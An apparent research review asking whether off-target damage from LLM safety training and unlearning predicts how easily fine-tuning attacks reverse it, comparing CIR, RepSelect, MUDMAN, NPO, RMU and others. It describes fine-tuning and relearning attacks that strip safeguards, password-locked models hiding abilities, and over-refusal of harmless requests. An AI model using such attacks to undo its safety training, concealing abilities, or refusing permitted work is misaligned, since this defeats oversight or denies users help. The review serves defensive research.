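# Does off-target capability damage predict how easily safety training is undone?

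## The question, and how damage and reversal are measured

A large language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, where it learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Some of that text concerns pathogens, hacking tools or cruelty, so developers follow pretraining with safety interventions, which are further training that discourages the model from using some of what it has learnt or tries to remove the knowledge altogether. These interventions have two well-known weaknesses: they often harm abilities that nobody meant to change, and they are often undone by a modest amount of later training. The question is whether visible damage to a model's other abilities predicts that its safety training will be easier to undo.

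The later training is fine-tuning, which means further adjusting a working model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) on a smaller, more specific set of examples. Companies routinely do this to suit a model to their own documents or customers. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can fine-tune it, and some developers sell fine-tuning as a service. Developers also use fine-tuning to install most safety behaviour, so it is not very surprising that fine-tuning can remove it.

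An answer would be useful because damage is much easier to check than durability. A developer can measure damage by running some test questions, but measuring durability requires attacking the model with fine-tuning at many settings. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) lists the effort this takes among the limitations of its own test. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (Sondej and Yang, 2025) claims that damage does predict reversal, but its evidence concerns unlearning, so the claim remains a conjecture for the other interventions until somebody tests it there.

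### The interventions

Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. In the simplest version, developers collect such requests, write a refusal for each and fine-tune the model to reproduce the refusals. In preference learning, they supply both a refusal and a harmful answer to each request, and train the model to raise the probability of the refusal relative to the harmful answer.

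In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers. Developers train a second model to predict which answer people will prefer, then train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. People reward helpfulness and tone as well as harmlessness, so RLHF changes far more than refusals, and its side effects are hard to separate from its intended effects.

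*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced circuit breakers, a training method that changes a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text. The training pushes the activations on harmful content away from their original values, so that a harmful reply should break down partway even when a user has got past the model's refusal.

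Unlearning tries to remove particular knowledge or tendencies from the weights. The developer specifies a forget set, the examples whose influence should go, and a retain set, examples on which behaviour should stay the same. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, write the general problem as

$$\min_\theta \; \ell_f(\theta; D_f) + \lambda\, \ell_r(\theta; D_r)$$

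where θ stands for the weights, $\ell_f$ is a penalty for remembering the forget set $D_f$, $\ell_r$ is a penalty for changing on the retain set $D_r$, and λ sets how much the retain set counts.

Methods differ mostly in $\ell_f$. Gradient difference raises the ordinary training loss on the forget set. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) treats forget examples as dispreferred answers. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) steers the activations on forget text towards a random direction, and other methods train the model to reply that it does not know. The categories of intervention overlap. For example, Fan and colleagues include the circuit-breaker method among the twelve unlearning methods they compare.

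### Measuring off-target damage

Off-target damage, which some papers call disruption, is loss of ability or change of behaviour on material that the intervention did not target. For unlearning, the ideal comparison would be with a model trained from scratch without the forget set. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) defines the damage that way, as degradation that retraining would have avoided. A model that had never read about a certain virus would also do worse on some neighbouring questions, and that loss is legitimate. But retraining a large model costs too much, so in practice researchers compare the model with its earlier self and accept that this mixes the two kinds of loss.

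The most direct measure is the rise in retain loss. For each word of the retain text one takes −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next, and averages. Sondej and Yang count a run as damaging once this average passes 100.1% of its starting value, which from a loss of 2.5 means a rise to 2.5025. That is a very fine threshold, and it is not comparable with the limit in Deeb and Roger's experiments, which allowed retain *accuracy* to fall by up to 5%. (Sondej and Yang describe that limit as 5% of the retain loss. Accuracy can stay put while loss climbs, because the right answer may remain the most probable one with less to spare.)

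Averaging is also the measure's main weakness, because gains on some passages cancel losses on others and damage tends to be local. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) found that, after unlearning, answers drifted most on the retain examples closest to the forget set in the model's representations. A retain set made up largely of distant examples can therefore hide a serious loss close to the target.

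KL divergence avoids the cancelling. At each position in a text it compares the probabilities $p_0(w)$ that the original model gives to every possible next word $w$ with the probabilities $p(w)$ that the altered model gives:

$$D_{KL}(p_0 \| p) = \sum_w p_0(w) \log \frac{p_0(w)}{p(w)}$$

The sum is zero when the two models agree exactly and positive otherwise, so a change in either direction counts. *RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) computes it on 128 passages of WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and reports that it is less noisy than retain loss and rises almost steadily during unlearning. To compare methods at the same level of damage, the paper stops each one when the divergence reaches 0.01.

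Two models with equal KL can have lost different amounts of capability. KL measures how far a model's predictions have moved on a chosen set of passages, and it doesn't distinguish a lost skill from a change in phrasing. When Sondej and colleagues loosened the KL budget to 0.3, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of academic subjects, fell from 0.713 to 0.494 for their own method, RepSelect. The older methods stayed between 0.68 and 0.72 at the budgets tested.

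MMLU is the most common evidence that an intervention did no harm, but it is weak evidence. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (Ko, Just and colleagues, 2025) tested a 7-billion-parameter model that had undergone RMU on biological hazards. Its MMLU score barely fell, from 0.585 to 0.574. Ko and colleagues then asked it harmless questions built from keywords in the forget set, and another language model graded the answers from 1 to 10. The average grade fell from 7.8 to 4.5, and 46% of the answers got the lowest grade. The unlearned model could not coherently explain how virology relates to other sciences. The paper also reports a failure rate of 98.7%, but for that test Ko and colleagues trained a second model to search for questions that broke the unlearned one and kept its successes. The figure therefore shows that such gaps in knowledge exist but doesn't measure how often ordinary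 users would encounter them.

Multiple-choice tests can miss capability damage, partly because of their format. To pick option B, a model only has to give B a higher probability than A, C and D, which it can still do after losing the ability to write a sentence. In an example from Fan and colleagues, an NPO-trained model and an RMU-trained model both pick a wrong option on a biosecurity question. When asked to answer in its own words, the NPO-trained model repeats a meaningless string. Across their tests, NPO looked about as good as RMU at preserving multiple-choice ability but clearly worse on free-form tasks.

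Measured damage also depends on the choice of questions. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, surveyed 72 unlearning papers and found that 82% relied on separate forget and retain questions. Methods could fail badly when the two were made even loosely dependent on each other. In some cases, this change revealed much more damage to retained knowledge than the original benchmark had shown.

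Refusal training needs a different measure because its typical side effect is over-refusal, a change in behaviour rather than a loss of knowledge. Over-refusal means declining harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a programmer asking how to kill a Python process (*Discern Truth from Falsehood*, 2026). It seems to happen because the harmful requests used in training also contain harmless phrasing, which models learn to refuse too. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) supports this with experiments in which refusal rates fell as the wording moved further from that of the harmful training requests. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, trace some over-refusal to stock refusal sentences, and got fewer false refusals at similar safety by training only on the reasons for refusing.

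The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless prompts that a model declines. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) audited 21 models and found rates from 0.26% to 40.70%, with almost no correlation (r = −0.032) between over-refusal and answering harmful requests. This is a reason not to treat damage as a sign of safety, but the audit compared finished models without fine-tuning them, so it doesn't show whether damage predicts how easily safety training is undone. The over-refusal rate also doesn't measure answer quality, so a model that answers every harmless prompt with nonsense has a rate of zero.

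All these measures can miss damage when the intervention includes training on a retain set, as most unlearning methods and circuit breakers do, because the retain penalty repairs performance on whatever the set covers. Three of the methods Ko and colleagues tested used TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, as the retain set, and all three scored higher on it after unlearning than the original model. In the same runs, the grades on neighbouring harmless questions fell from 7.3 to between 2.3 and 3.7. The circuit-breaker experiments similarly included XSTest, a standard over-refusal test, in the retain set, so a good XSTest score from those models is weak evidence about over-refusal in general.

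Repairing off-target damage can also undo unlearning, and in one case the two were nearly the same operation. Ko and colleagues fine-tuned one of their unlearned models on the same questions it had begun to fail. Its answers recovered, but its share of harmful responses also rose from zero to 10% with ordinary training and to 90% with a KL penalty. The penalty pulls a model back towards its original predictions, which helps explain the larger rise. New searches still found other questions that each repaired model failed.

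### Measuring reversal

Reversal means that further fine-tuning brings back behaviour or knowledge that an intervention had suppressed. Suppose a model answers a share $b$ of the forbidden questions before the intervention, $u$ after it, and $f$ after the further fine-tuning. Reversal can be reported as the final level, $f$; the absolute regain, $f - u$; or the fraction regained, $(f - u)/(b - u)$. These measures can disagree.

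| Model | Before | After unlearning | After fine-tuning | Absolute regain | Fraction regained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 60% | 30% | 45% | 15 points | 50% |
| B | 60% | 55% | 57% | 2 points | 40% |

Model A regains more of the unwanted knowledge than model B, both in points and as a fraction, so its unlearning was less durable by either measure. But B's unlearning removed almost nothing, so A still ends with less of that knowledge, 45% against 57%, and would be the better model to release if the concern is misuse.

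The same thing happens with real models. In one of Sondej and colleagues' experiments on biosecurity questions, the original model gave the correct answer an average probability of 16.0%. NPO lowered this to 13.7%, and fine-tuning brought it back to 14.8%. RepSelect lowered it to 2.0%, and fine-tuning brought it back to 3.8%. RepSelect did worse by absolute regain (1.8 points against 1.1) but much better by the fraction of the drop regained (roughly 13% against 48%), and its final probability was far lower.

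Papers measure reversal differently. Sondej and colleagues report the worst level over ten rounds of fine-tuning, reasoning that an attacker would stop at the best moment. Fan and colleagues rank robustness by the gap between performance before and after the attack. This is an absolute regain, so it favors methods that removed little. Deeb and Roger's "recovery rate" is a form of the final level, although its name suggests the fraction regained. It is the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining, divided by the *original* model's accuracy after the same retraining. If the original model in the invented example stayed at 60%, A would have a recovery rate of 75% and B would have one of 95%, reversing the order in the table's last column. The rate also cannot fall to zero on four-option questions, because guessing alone earns 25%.

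Dividing by a retrained original helps because fine-tuning may teach a model new things as well as restore what it lost. In the biosecurity experiment, the original model went from 16.0% to 16.8% under the same attack, so part of any regain may be new learning. A different weakness of the fraction regained is that it becomes unstable when $b - u$ is small. Deeb and Roger put the uncertainty in their accuracies at up to about 5.5 points, enough to account for all of the changes in model B's accuracy.

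For refusal training and circuit breakers, the usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers. The same arithmetic gives the fraction regained, but it requires the model's attack success rate before safety training, which outsiders cannot measure if the developer released only the finished version.

### What the fine-tuning data contain

How much of the suppressed behavior returns depends heavily on the fine-tuning examples. The harshest test uses harmful data, which means harmful requests with compliant answers for a refusal-trained model, or the forget set for an unlearned one. Undoing refusal training takes very little of this data. That finding goes back to *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), where ten adversarial examples were enough, according to *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026).

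Benign fine-tuning uses harmless data with no intent to undo safety training. The 2023 experiments found that it weakens refusals too, though less. The effect varies a good deal with the data. Earlier work reviewed in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found the largest effects from examples containing lists, bullet points or mathematical formats. Some data also fall into a grey zone because they look harmless but are designed to change what a model refuses. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes rewording innocent requests until a model tends to refuse them, then training it on ordinary answers to see when the new willingness spreads to harmful requests. Results from such data should not count as evidence about what happens when a company fine-tunes a model on its support tickets.

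Reversal is also harder to measure for unlearning, because fine-tuning on the forgotten facts may teach them again even if unlearning had removed every trace. Deeb and Roger avoid this by fine-tuning on related facts that exclude the tested ones. They unlearn a whole collection, such as the years of twentieth-century events, retrain on four fifths of it and test on the remaining fifth. Knowing when one event happened should not reveal the date of another, so any facts the model recovers must have still been in the weights. As a check, they trained a model on most of a set of invented birthdays it had never seen, and its accuracy on the rest rose to at most 31.2%. For knowledge from pretraining, recovery rates were at least 88% for every method they tried.

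Recovery also depends on where the knowledge came from. When Deeb and Roger inserted the birthdays by fine-tuning before unlearning them, recovery rates for two of the three methods dropped below 35%. Benchmarks that insert their target knowledge before unlearning it, a common design according to *PreUnlearn* (2026), may therefore make unlearning look more durable than it is.

Milder relearning tests use harmless text on the same subject, or text on something else entirely. Sondej and colleagues ran all three kinds on the same models:

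| Fine-tuning data | Original model | After NPO | After RepSelect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 16.0% | 13.7% | 2.0% |
| Related hazardous facts, tested ones excluded | 16.8% | 14.8% | 3.8% |
| Harmless biology text | 16.6% | 14.2% | 2.1% |
| Unrelated Wikipedia text | 16.3% | 13.7% | 2.0% |

The format of the fine-tuning text matters as well as its subject. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), sentences about the same people in a new format did not bring forgotten answers back, but sentences about other people in the old format did. Fan and colleagues add that the ranking of methods can change with the fine-tuning data. NPO held up better than RMU against relearning on the forget set, but worse, by multiple-choice accuracy, against fine-tuning on unrelated tasks. A claim that damage predicts reversal therefore has to specify the fine-tuning data.

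### Three versions of the hypothesis

"Damage predicts reversal" can mean three things. During an unlearning run, accuracy on the forget set falls, and at some point off-target damage begins. The within-run hypothesis is that fine-tuning restores what the model lost after that point but not what it lost before. The between-run hypothesis is that when one method is applied at different strengths or learning rates, the training is easier to reverse in the more damaged models. The between-method hypothesis is the same claim about models trained with different methods, or with different kinds of intervention such as refusal training and circuit breakers.

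Evidence for one of these does not establish the others. For example, if runs of method X with damage of 1% and 2% regain 10% and 20% of what they removed, while runs of method Y with damage of 5% and 6% regain 5% and 15%, then more damage goes with more regain within each method, yet Y is on average both more damaging and more durable. Experiments with a fixed damage budget raise a related difficulty because they deliberately hold measured damage roughly constant. When NPO and RepSelect regain very different amounts under the same budget, the amount of KL divergence cannot explain the difference.

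Stronger safety training usually removes more and does more off-target damage. A run that removes almost nothing also has almost nothing to regain, so damage and absolute regain will tend to rise together across runs even if they are otherwise unrelated. Testing the between-run hypothesis therefore requires measuring regain as a fraction of what was removed, or comparing runs that removed about the same amount.

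Even a reliable association between damage and reversal could have several explanations. Damage might cause reversal. Sondej and Yang (2025) give roughly this account, in which unlearning breaks general representations that harmful and harmless knowledge share, and fine-tuning on related material repairs them, bringing the harmful knowledge back. Or damage and reversal might share a cause. The 2026 *RepSelect* paper leans toward this view, arguing that existing methods edit directions inside the model that harmless text also uses and that a fine-tuning attacker can easily recover, so the choice of directions causes both the damage and the fragility. There is experimental support for the idea that entanglement between different kinds of knowledge increases damage. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) reports that small models trained to keep biology separate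 from other knowledge suffer less damage at the same level of forgetting. The idea that entanglement also makes reversal easier needs its own evidence. Finally, damage might only be a correlate of reversal, tracking something like the number of training steps in the experiments so far but not necessarily in later ones.

These accounts imply different outcomes when a developer repairs the damage before release. If broken shared representations suppress the harmful knowledge, the repair itself should restore that knowledge, without any attacker. If damage and fragility only share a cause, retain-set training could restore the test scores, removing the warning sign, while leaving the safety training as easy to undo as before.

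## Experiments that follow damage through a single unlearning run

The within-run hypothesis began as an explanation for a failed defence. Deeb and Roger chose the strength of each unlearning run so that accuracy on retained material fell by no more than 5%, because an unlearned model should still be good at other things. They then recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy from the supposedly unlearned models. They did not suggest that the damage to retained material had caused the unlearning to fail.

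If anything, they worried that the limit was too strict to let the methods remove the information. They loosened it to 10%, then 30%, then dropped it, but fine-tuning on other facts still often brought the accuracy back. In one series of runs, they strengthened RMU until retain accuracy fell to 25%, the level of guessing. After fine-tuning, the model could still date twentieth-century events.

These results fit the idea that damaging unlearning is easy to reverse. But recovery was already close to its ceiling at the 5% limit, so they don't show whether more damage leads to more reversal, or what happens when there is almost no damage. A few per cent of damage also doesn't make unlearning reversible by itself. Under the same limit, two of the three methods kept recovery below 35% on the invented birthdays, although that knowledge had only just been added by fine-tuning.

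### The case for selective updates

Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, approached the problem from the low-damage end. Most unlearning methods break things and then train on the retain set to repair them. MUDMAN tries to avoid the breakage, using a rule that its inventors call disruption masking. The rule decides separately for every weight whether to allow an update. If $g_u$ is the gradient of the unlearning objective for one weight and $g_r$ is the gradient of the retain loss for the same weight, then

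$$g_{\text{final}} = m\, g_u$$

where m is 1 if the product $g_u g_r$ is positive, so that both gradients point the same way, and 0 if it is not.

Training subtracts a small multiple α of $g_{\text{final}}$ from the weights. To first order, this changes the retain loss by

$$-\alpha \sum_i g_{r,i}\, g_{\text{final},i}$$

where the sum runs over all the weights. No term in the sum can be negative, so the retain loss should not rise. This holds only for small steps and only for the text behind $g_r$ (in practice a running average over recent batches), so the model can still lose abilities that the retain set doesn't cover.

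MUDMAN also trains a copy of the model on the forget set and takes its unlearning gradients from that copy. The reasoning is that ordinary unlearning soon makes the harmful circuits dormant, and backpropagation, which computes the gradients, cannot find dormant circuits to erase them further. The circuits are active again in a copy that has relearned the material.

Sondej and colleagues tested this by trying to remove either the ability to write Python or knowledge of hazardous biology from three models with 14 million to about a billion parameters. They tried hundreds of settings per method, rejected every run that exceeded a damage cap, and scored the others after relearning. MUDMAN beat TAR, an earlier method that also trains against a simulated attacker, by 40%, mostly because of the masking.

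This is indirect evidence for a link between damage and reversal. Every method had the same cap, so the experiment compared methods rather than levels of damage, and masking may have helped simply by allowing more unlearning within the cap. The cap was also looser than the threshold the same group proposed three months later. In the Python experiments, the retain loss could rise by 0.05 to allow for random fluctuations. From a starting loss of 2.5, that is a 2% rise, twenty times the later threshold.

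Sondej, Yang and Windys (2025), in *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective [Progress Report]*, turned the result into a general argument. When they made a model unlearn that Paris is the capital of France, it also unlearned that Rome is the capital of Italy, about 75% as strongly. One way to make "Paris" less likely is to weaken the model's grasp of the word "capital", and nothing in the training discourages this. If facts about pathogens disappear in the same way, because the model has lost some general knowledge of biology, it isn't surprising that training on other biology brings them back.

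### Roger's objections

Fabien Roger, coauthor of the 2024 test, raised several problems in the comments under the progress report. One was that the results might only show that the attacker had stopped too early. Roger wanted to see accuracy plotted over the course of relearning, since any unlearning looks durable if the attack is short enough. The MUDMAN experiments were open to this criticism because their attack used a fixed amount of computation and the forget set itself, so it could not show whether knowledge was gone or only slow to return. The MUDMAN paper had listed the Deeb and Roger test, which uses separate sets of facts, as a way this question could be settled.

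Roger also distrusted a plot that compared unlearning with and without masking. Without masking, the retain loss rose so far that the model would have been close to useless, and Roger guessed that it would barely rise with better settings. According to the reply, a slower unlearning rate would have let the retain training keep up better, though still not perfectly, and the run would have taken much longer. This matters for the hypothesis because the retain loss depends on the speed of training and the amount of repair done along the way, as well as on what the unlearning broke.

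The biology results also looked weak to Roger. Unlearning had raised the loss on the forget text by about 0.3, yet accuracy on questions about hazardous biology had fallen less than one would expect. The reply agreed and attributed this to a method that was still not selective enough and a forget set that overlapped little with the questions. It then described newer results, in which accuracy fell from 40% to 28% with only a tiny rise in retain loss, even without retain training, and the unlearning strongly resisted fine-tuning on separate facts. The newer method removed irrelevant representations before computing the gradients, which became the basis of CIR.

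In the same reply, the author was unsure whether to compare techniques at equal computation, equal damage or equal unlearning. The damage threshold began as a convenient stopping point during development, when the author found it most useful to skip retain training, unlearn until a small amount of damage appeared, and see which technique had unlearned the most.

### Fifty runs and a threshold of 0.1%

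Sondej and Yang published the promised follow-up in September 2025. They used Meta's 8-billion-parameter model Llama-3.1-8B and the cybersecurity part of WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. They did 50 unlearning runs with CIR, which removes components common to many training texts before computing each update. They varied the loss functions, the learning rate and the number of components removed, and left out retain training in some runs.

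They split each run at the point where the retain loss passed 100.1% of its starting value. They then attacked the unlearned models by fine-tuning and checked that each attack had converged, which deals with Roger's first objection. Fine-tuning restored accuracy at most to its level at the split. Suppose a run lowered accuracy from 60% to 45% before the split and to 30% by the end. Fine-tuning might return it to 40% or 45%, but not to 60%. The unlearning done after the split sometimes partly survived.

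A rise of 0.0025 on a loss of 2.5 corresponds to the model's probability for the correct next word falling from 20% to 19.95%. If the finding generalised, developers would have a stopping rule with almost no downside.

Sondej and Yang then reran CIR with a budget of 1%, ten times the previous one, and accuracy after the attack improved little relative to that increase. They took this as support for the hypothesis, because all the extra unlearning had happened while the model was being damaged.

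An obvious objection is that accuracy had already dropped to the level of guessing and could not be expected to fall further. They answer that the probability of *generating* the harmful answer kept falling, so the model was still unlearning, just not durably. This shows that unlearning continued before the attack, but it only partly answers the objection, because they still judged durability by multiple-choice accuracy, which levels off at guessing.

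The floor is probably above 25% here, because a model with no remaining knowledge of hacking can still beat chance on some questions by picking the longest option. Sondej and Yang noticed that among 21 questions on which the attack raised accuracy, the correct answer was the longest option 52% of the time, compared with 14% for the other seven questions. A better test would measure the probability of generating the answer *after* the attack, as the group's next paper did.

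### How much the fifty runs can support

The runs are not fully independent, because they share a method, a model and a small dataset. In the paper's comparison of methods on cybersecurity, fine-tuning uses four fifths of the 165 questions, which leaves 33 for the test. Consistent results across fifty such runs are good evidence about CIR and those questions, but much weaker evidence about unlearning in general.

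The hypothesis is also hard to check on older methods. Sondej and Yang stopped gradient difference and circuit breakers at the same 0.1% threshold, but even after tuning, neither method had lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point by then, so there was almost no unlearning without damage whose durability they could have tested.

This also weakens their explanation of the 2024 result. They argue that Deeb and Roger found near-zero robustness because the experiment allowed too much damage. But gradient difference, one of the methods in that experiment, would probably have unlearned almost nothing under a 0.1% damage limit, rather than unlearning durably. The choice of method seems to matter at least as much as the limit.

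Another problem is that Sondej and Yang chose the threshold by trial and error. Lowering it moves the split earlier in the run, when accuracy is higher, so accuracy after fine-tuning is more likely to stay below its level at the split. If the split were at the very start, the rule would mean only that fine-tuning won't raise accuracy above where it began, which is nearly always true. Someone who chooses the threshold afterwards can therefore nearly always find one that works. The finding is interesting only to the extent that a lot of unlearning happens before the split. With CIR it does, since the paper's main results come from runs that stopped at 0.1% and still resisted the attack. But a fair test would require fixing the threshold in advance and applying it to new runs, preferably with another model.

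The crossing point is also hard to locate. The MUDMAN experiments allowed for fluctuations of 0.05 in the retain loss, 20 times the 0.0025 rise. The evaluations may have been less noisy by September, but noise was one of the group's reasons for replacing retain loss with KL divergence in the 2026 RepSelect paper. Retain training makes the crossing even harder to locate, because the improvements it brings can delay the split.

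### Damage or lateness?

A more serious problem is that damage builds up over time, so updates after the split also come later in the run. The fifty runs would look much the same if late updates were fragile for a reason unrelated to damage.

There is some evidence that late updates are more fragile. In early experiments for the RepSelect paper, Sondej and colleagues searched for good settings and consistently ended up with runs of only one or two passes through the forget set. Longer runs suppressed the answers more strongly before the attack but held up less well after it. They inferred that later updates are less robust than earlier ones. If those searches used the paper's standard cap on KL divergence, the timing of updates mattered even among runs with similar limits on damage.

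The dormancy idea behind MUDMAN could explain why this might happen. Early in a run the hazardous circuit is active, so the gradients target it and the updates erase some of it. Once the circuit becomes inactive, the gradients target whatever else still makes the answer likely, and an attacker may easily reverse those updates. Under this account, damage would be a symptom of the change of target. One failed experiment in the progress report fits this account reasonably well. The group located the unwanted circuit once, at the start, and kept unlearning it. Only at first did this work about as well as relearning the material in a copy of the model, apparently because the stored description of the circuit went out of date.

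The fifty runs count against lateness, at least in its simplest form. They used different learning rates, so they presumably crossed the threshold after different numbers of updates, yet a rule based on the retain loss still described them. That would be a strange coincidence if only the number of updates mattered. But a high learning rate speeds up both the unlearning and the damage, so in each run the circuit might go dormant at about the time the loss starts to rise.

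One could separate the explanations by damaging a model before unlearning starts, say with a little random noise in the weights, so that the early updates happen in a damaged model. If those updates still proved durable, measuring damage would be useful only as a rough indication of how far the run had progressed.

### When a larger damage budget bought more durability

The RepSelect paper also has the most direct test of what happens when unlearning continues well past the first damage. Sondej and colleagues ran each unlearning method on Llama-3.1-8B, using the biology part of WMDP, until the model's KL divergence on WikiText reached a budget, which they varied from 0.003 to 0.3. They attacked the last version of the model within each budget in the same way, by fine-tuning it on hazardous facts other than the tested ones. They then measured the average probability that the model gave to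 the correct answer.

| Model | Answer probability after fine-tuning | MMLU accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 16.8% | 0.713 |
| RepSelect, KL budget 0.003 | 7.7% | about 0.69 to 0.70 |
| RepSelect, KL budget 0.3 | 0.5% | 0.494 |

RepSelect had a hundred times the damage budget but left the attacker with about a fifteenth of the answer probability, which is the opposite of what the between-run hypothesis predicts.

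It is also hard to square with a general version of the within-run hypothesis, although the two papers measure damage differently. A rough conversion is possible. If the words of a text were drawn from the original model's own predictions $p_0$, the expected rise in loss on switching to the altered model $p$ would be

$$\sum_w p_0(w)\left[-\log p(w)\right] - \sum_w p_0(w)\left[-\log p_0(w)\right] = D_{KL}(p_0 \| p)$$

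On such text, a 0.1% rise from a loss of 2.5 equals a KL divergence of 0.0025. Real text doesn't follow the model's predictions exactly, and the retain loss can fall while the divergence grows, so this gives only the order of magnitude. It suggests that the smallest budget in the sweep was about as large as the September threshold and that the largest was about a hundred times larger. If fine-tuning restored everything that RepSelect removed after the threshold, the answer probability after the attack should have levelled off near 7.7%, but it kept falling.

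More damage also went with less reversal when reversal is measured by the fraction regained rather than the final level given in the table. The original model started at 16.0% before any fine-tuning. At the largest budget, the attacked model ended at 0.5%, so even if unlearning had reduced the probability to zero, fine-tuning regained at most 0.5 of 16 points, or about 3%. At the standard budget of 0.01, the fraction was roughly 13%.

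Damage to general ability could explain why the most damaged model resisted the attack, but it doesn't explain the results at the lower end of the sweep. The most damaged model's MMLU accuracy of 0.494 means that it had lost nearly half of its advantage over guessing, and the attacker had only 282 sentences to train on. An attacker with more data might have restored both the general ability and the hazardous knowledge. Extreme damage must protect against such attacks, because no short fine-tuning attack would restore a model's knowledge of biology if its weights had been randomized. At the lower end, however, the answer probability after the attack fell from 7.7% to 3.8% between budgets of 0.003 and 0.01, while MMLU accuracy stayed between 0.687 and 0.704 at every budget up to 0.03.

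Heavy damage doesn't guarantee durable unlearning either. Deeb and Roger's strongest RMU runs reduced accuracy on the retain set to the level of guessing, but fine-tuning still recovered the dates. RepSelect did less general damage and left almost nothing to recover. These experiments used different facts and different tests of general ability, so the comparison is loose, but the difference in recovery is very large.

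Smaller differences show up within CIR. When Sondej and Yang searched for the best layers to edit, they stopped every run at 0.5% damage and used no retain training. Accuracy after the attack still ranged from 37.4% to 48.2%, depending only on which layers they edited.

Extra unlearning seemed to help a lot with RepSelect but little with CIR. Part of the reason may be the difference in measures, since answer probability can keep falling after multiple-choice accuracy has hit its floor. The subject matter also differed, with biology in one case and cybersecurity in the other. A third possible reason is that RepSelect normally computes its whole update from the starting weights, so a larger budget just means a longer step in the same direction. It would then have no late updates like CIR's, and the gradients would never change target. However, the sweep allowed up to 100 passes through the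 forget set, so it is not a clean test of this idea.

### Where the hypothesis still holds

All of the evidence for durable, undamaging unlearning so far concerns facts. The same group has had less success removing tendencies. In the discussion under the progress report, they described applying their selective technique to a tendency to make threats. The technique caused less disruption than the baseline, but the tendency still came back under adversarial fine-tuning, perhaps a little more slowly.

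In the later RepSelect experiments, too, removal that did very little damage was not durable. Sondej and colleagues lowered the average probability of each word in harmful answers to questions about animals from 15.6% to 12.8% while staying within the 0.01 budget. Fine-tuning then raised it to 17.8%, above its original level. Some of that rise is new learning, because fine-tuning makes the original model more harmful too.

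There is good reason to expect this, because a model can behave as before on harmless text, and so show low damage, while merely hiding an ability. Roger had asked for experiments on password-locked models, which developers train to conceal an ability unless the prompt contains a password. The ability is still in the weights, and a well-made lock need not disturb anything else, so a low damage reading on such a model would be falsely reassuring.

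The evidence supports only a narrow, one-sided form of the within-run hypothesis. When CIR removed cybersecurity facts from Llama-3.1-8B without measurably raising the retain loss, those facts mostly stayed removed. The other half of the hypothesis, that fine-tuning restores whatever a model loses after the damage begins, held for most of the CIR runs but seems to fail for RepSelect. The between-run hypothesis has less support, since the sweep that tests it most directly showed the opposite pattern. For someone unlearning facts with CIR, the first sign of damage is a reason to stop. Stopping at that point with RepSelect would have left the answers about twice as likely after an attack as they were at the standard budget, with no clear gain in general ability.

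## Comparisons across unlearning methods

The experiments so far mostly varied the strength of a single method. A developer choosing between methods needs to know whether the more damaging one is also easier to undo. Published comparisons have produced conflicting results, partly because they used different fine-tuning data and different measures of damage.

### The standard methods

*Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) compares five established methods with a new one it proposes. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by raising the loss on the forget set. It has no natural stopping point and does nothing to protect other abilities. GradDiff (gradient difference) adds ordinary training on the retain set.

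NPO starts out like gradient ascent but eases off. If π is the probability that the model now gives to a forbidden answer and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model's probability, NPO multiplies gradient ascent's push by

$$\frac{2}{1 + (\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi)^{\beta}}$$

where β is a small positive constant. The factor equals 1 at the start and shrinks towards zero as the answer becomes less likely.

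RMU steers the model's activations on forget text towards a random direction and keeps its activations on retain text near their original values. Selective pruning needs no training and sets neurons to zero if they respond much more strongly to forget text than to retain text. Chen and colleagues' own method, forget-retain pruning (FRP), does the same for individual weights, with an optional penalty that spares weights the model relies on for retain text.

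### Seven models at two sizes

Chen and colleagues used TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They fine-tuned models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on all the authors, then had them unlearn 2, 10 or 20. The attack was one pass of further fine-tuning on the retained authors, the forgotten authors, or both.

The paper measures remaining knowledge by extraction strength, which depends on how much of an answer one must supply before the model completes the rest word for word. A score near 1 means the model needs almost none of the answer. Utility is the geometric mean of nine scores on material the model should keep, so it is zero if any of those scores is zero.

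Chen and colleagues did not correlate damage with regain. The ranks in brackets and the correlations below were newly calculated from their averages, with only seven points at each size. Utility lost is how far a model's utility falls below that of a model that was never trained on the forgotten authors. Regain is the average rise in extraction strength across the three attacks.

| Method | Utility lost, 1B | Regain, 1B | Utility lost, 3B | Regain, 3B |
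| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient ascent | 0.397 (1) | 0.193 (3) | 0.274 (1) | 0.230 (3) |
| GradDiff | 0.098 (6) | 0.198 (2) | 0.074 (4) | 0.267 (2) |
| NPO | 0.109 (4) | 0.122 (4) | −0.005 (6) | 0.106 (5) |
| RMU | 0.035 (7) | 0.420 (1) | −0.006 (7) | 0.284 (1) |
| Selective pruning | 0.110 (3) | 0.079 (5) | 0.069 (5) | 0.204 (4) |
| FRP, no penalty | 0.212 (2) | 0.029 (7) | 0.159 (2) | 0.049 (7) |
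| FRP, with penalty | 0.102 (5) | 0.058 (6) | 0.103 (3) | 0.058 (6) |

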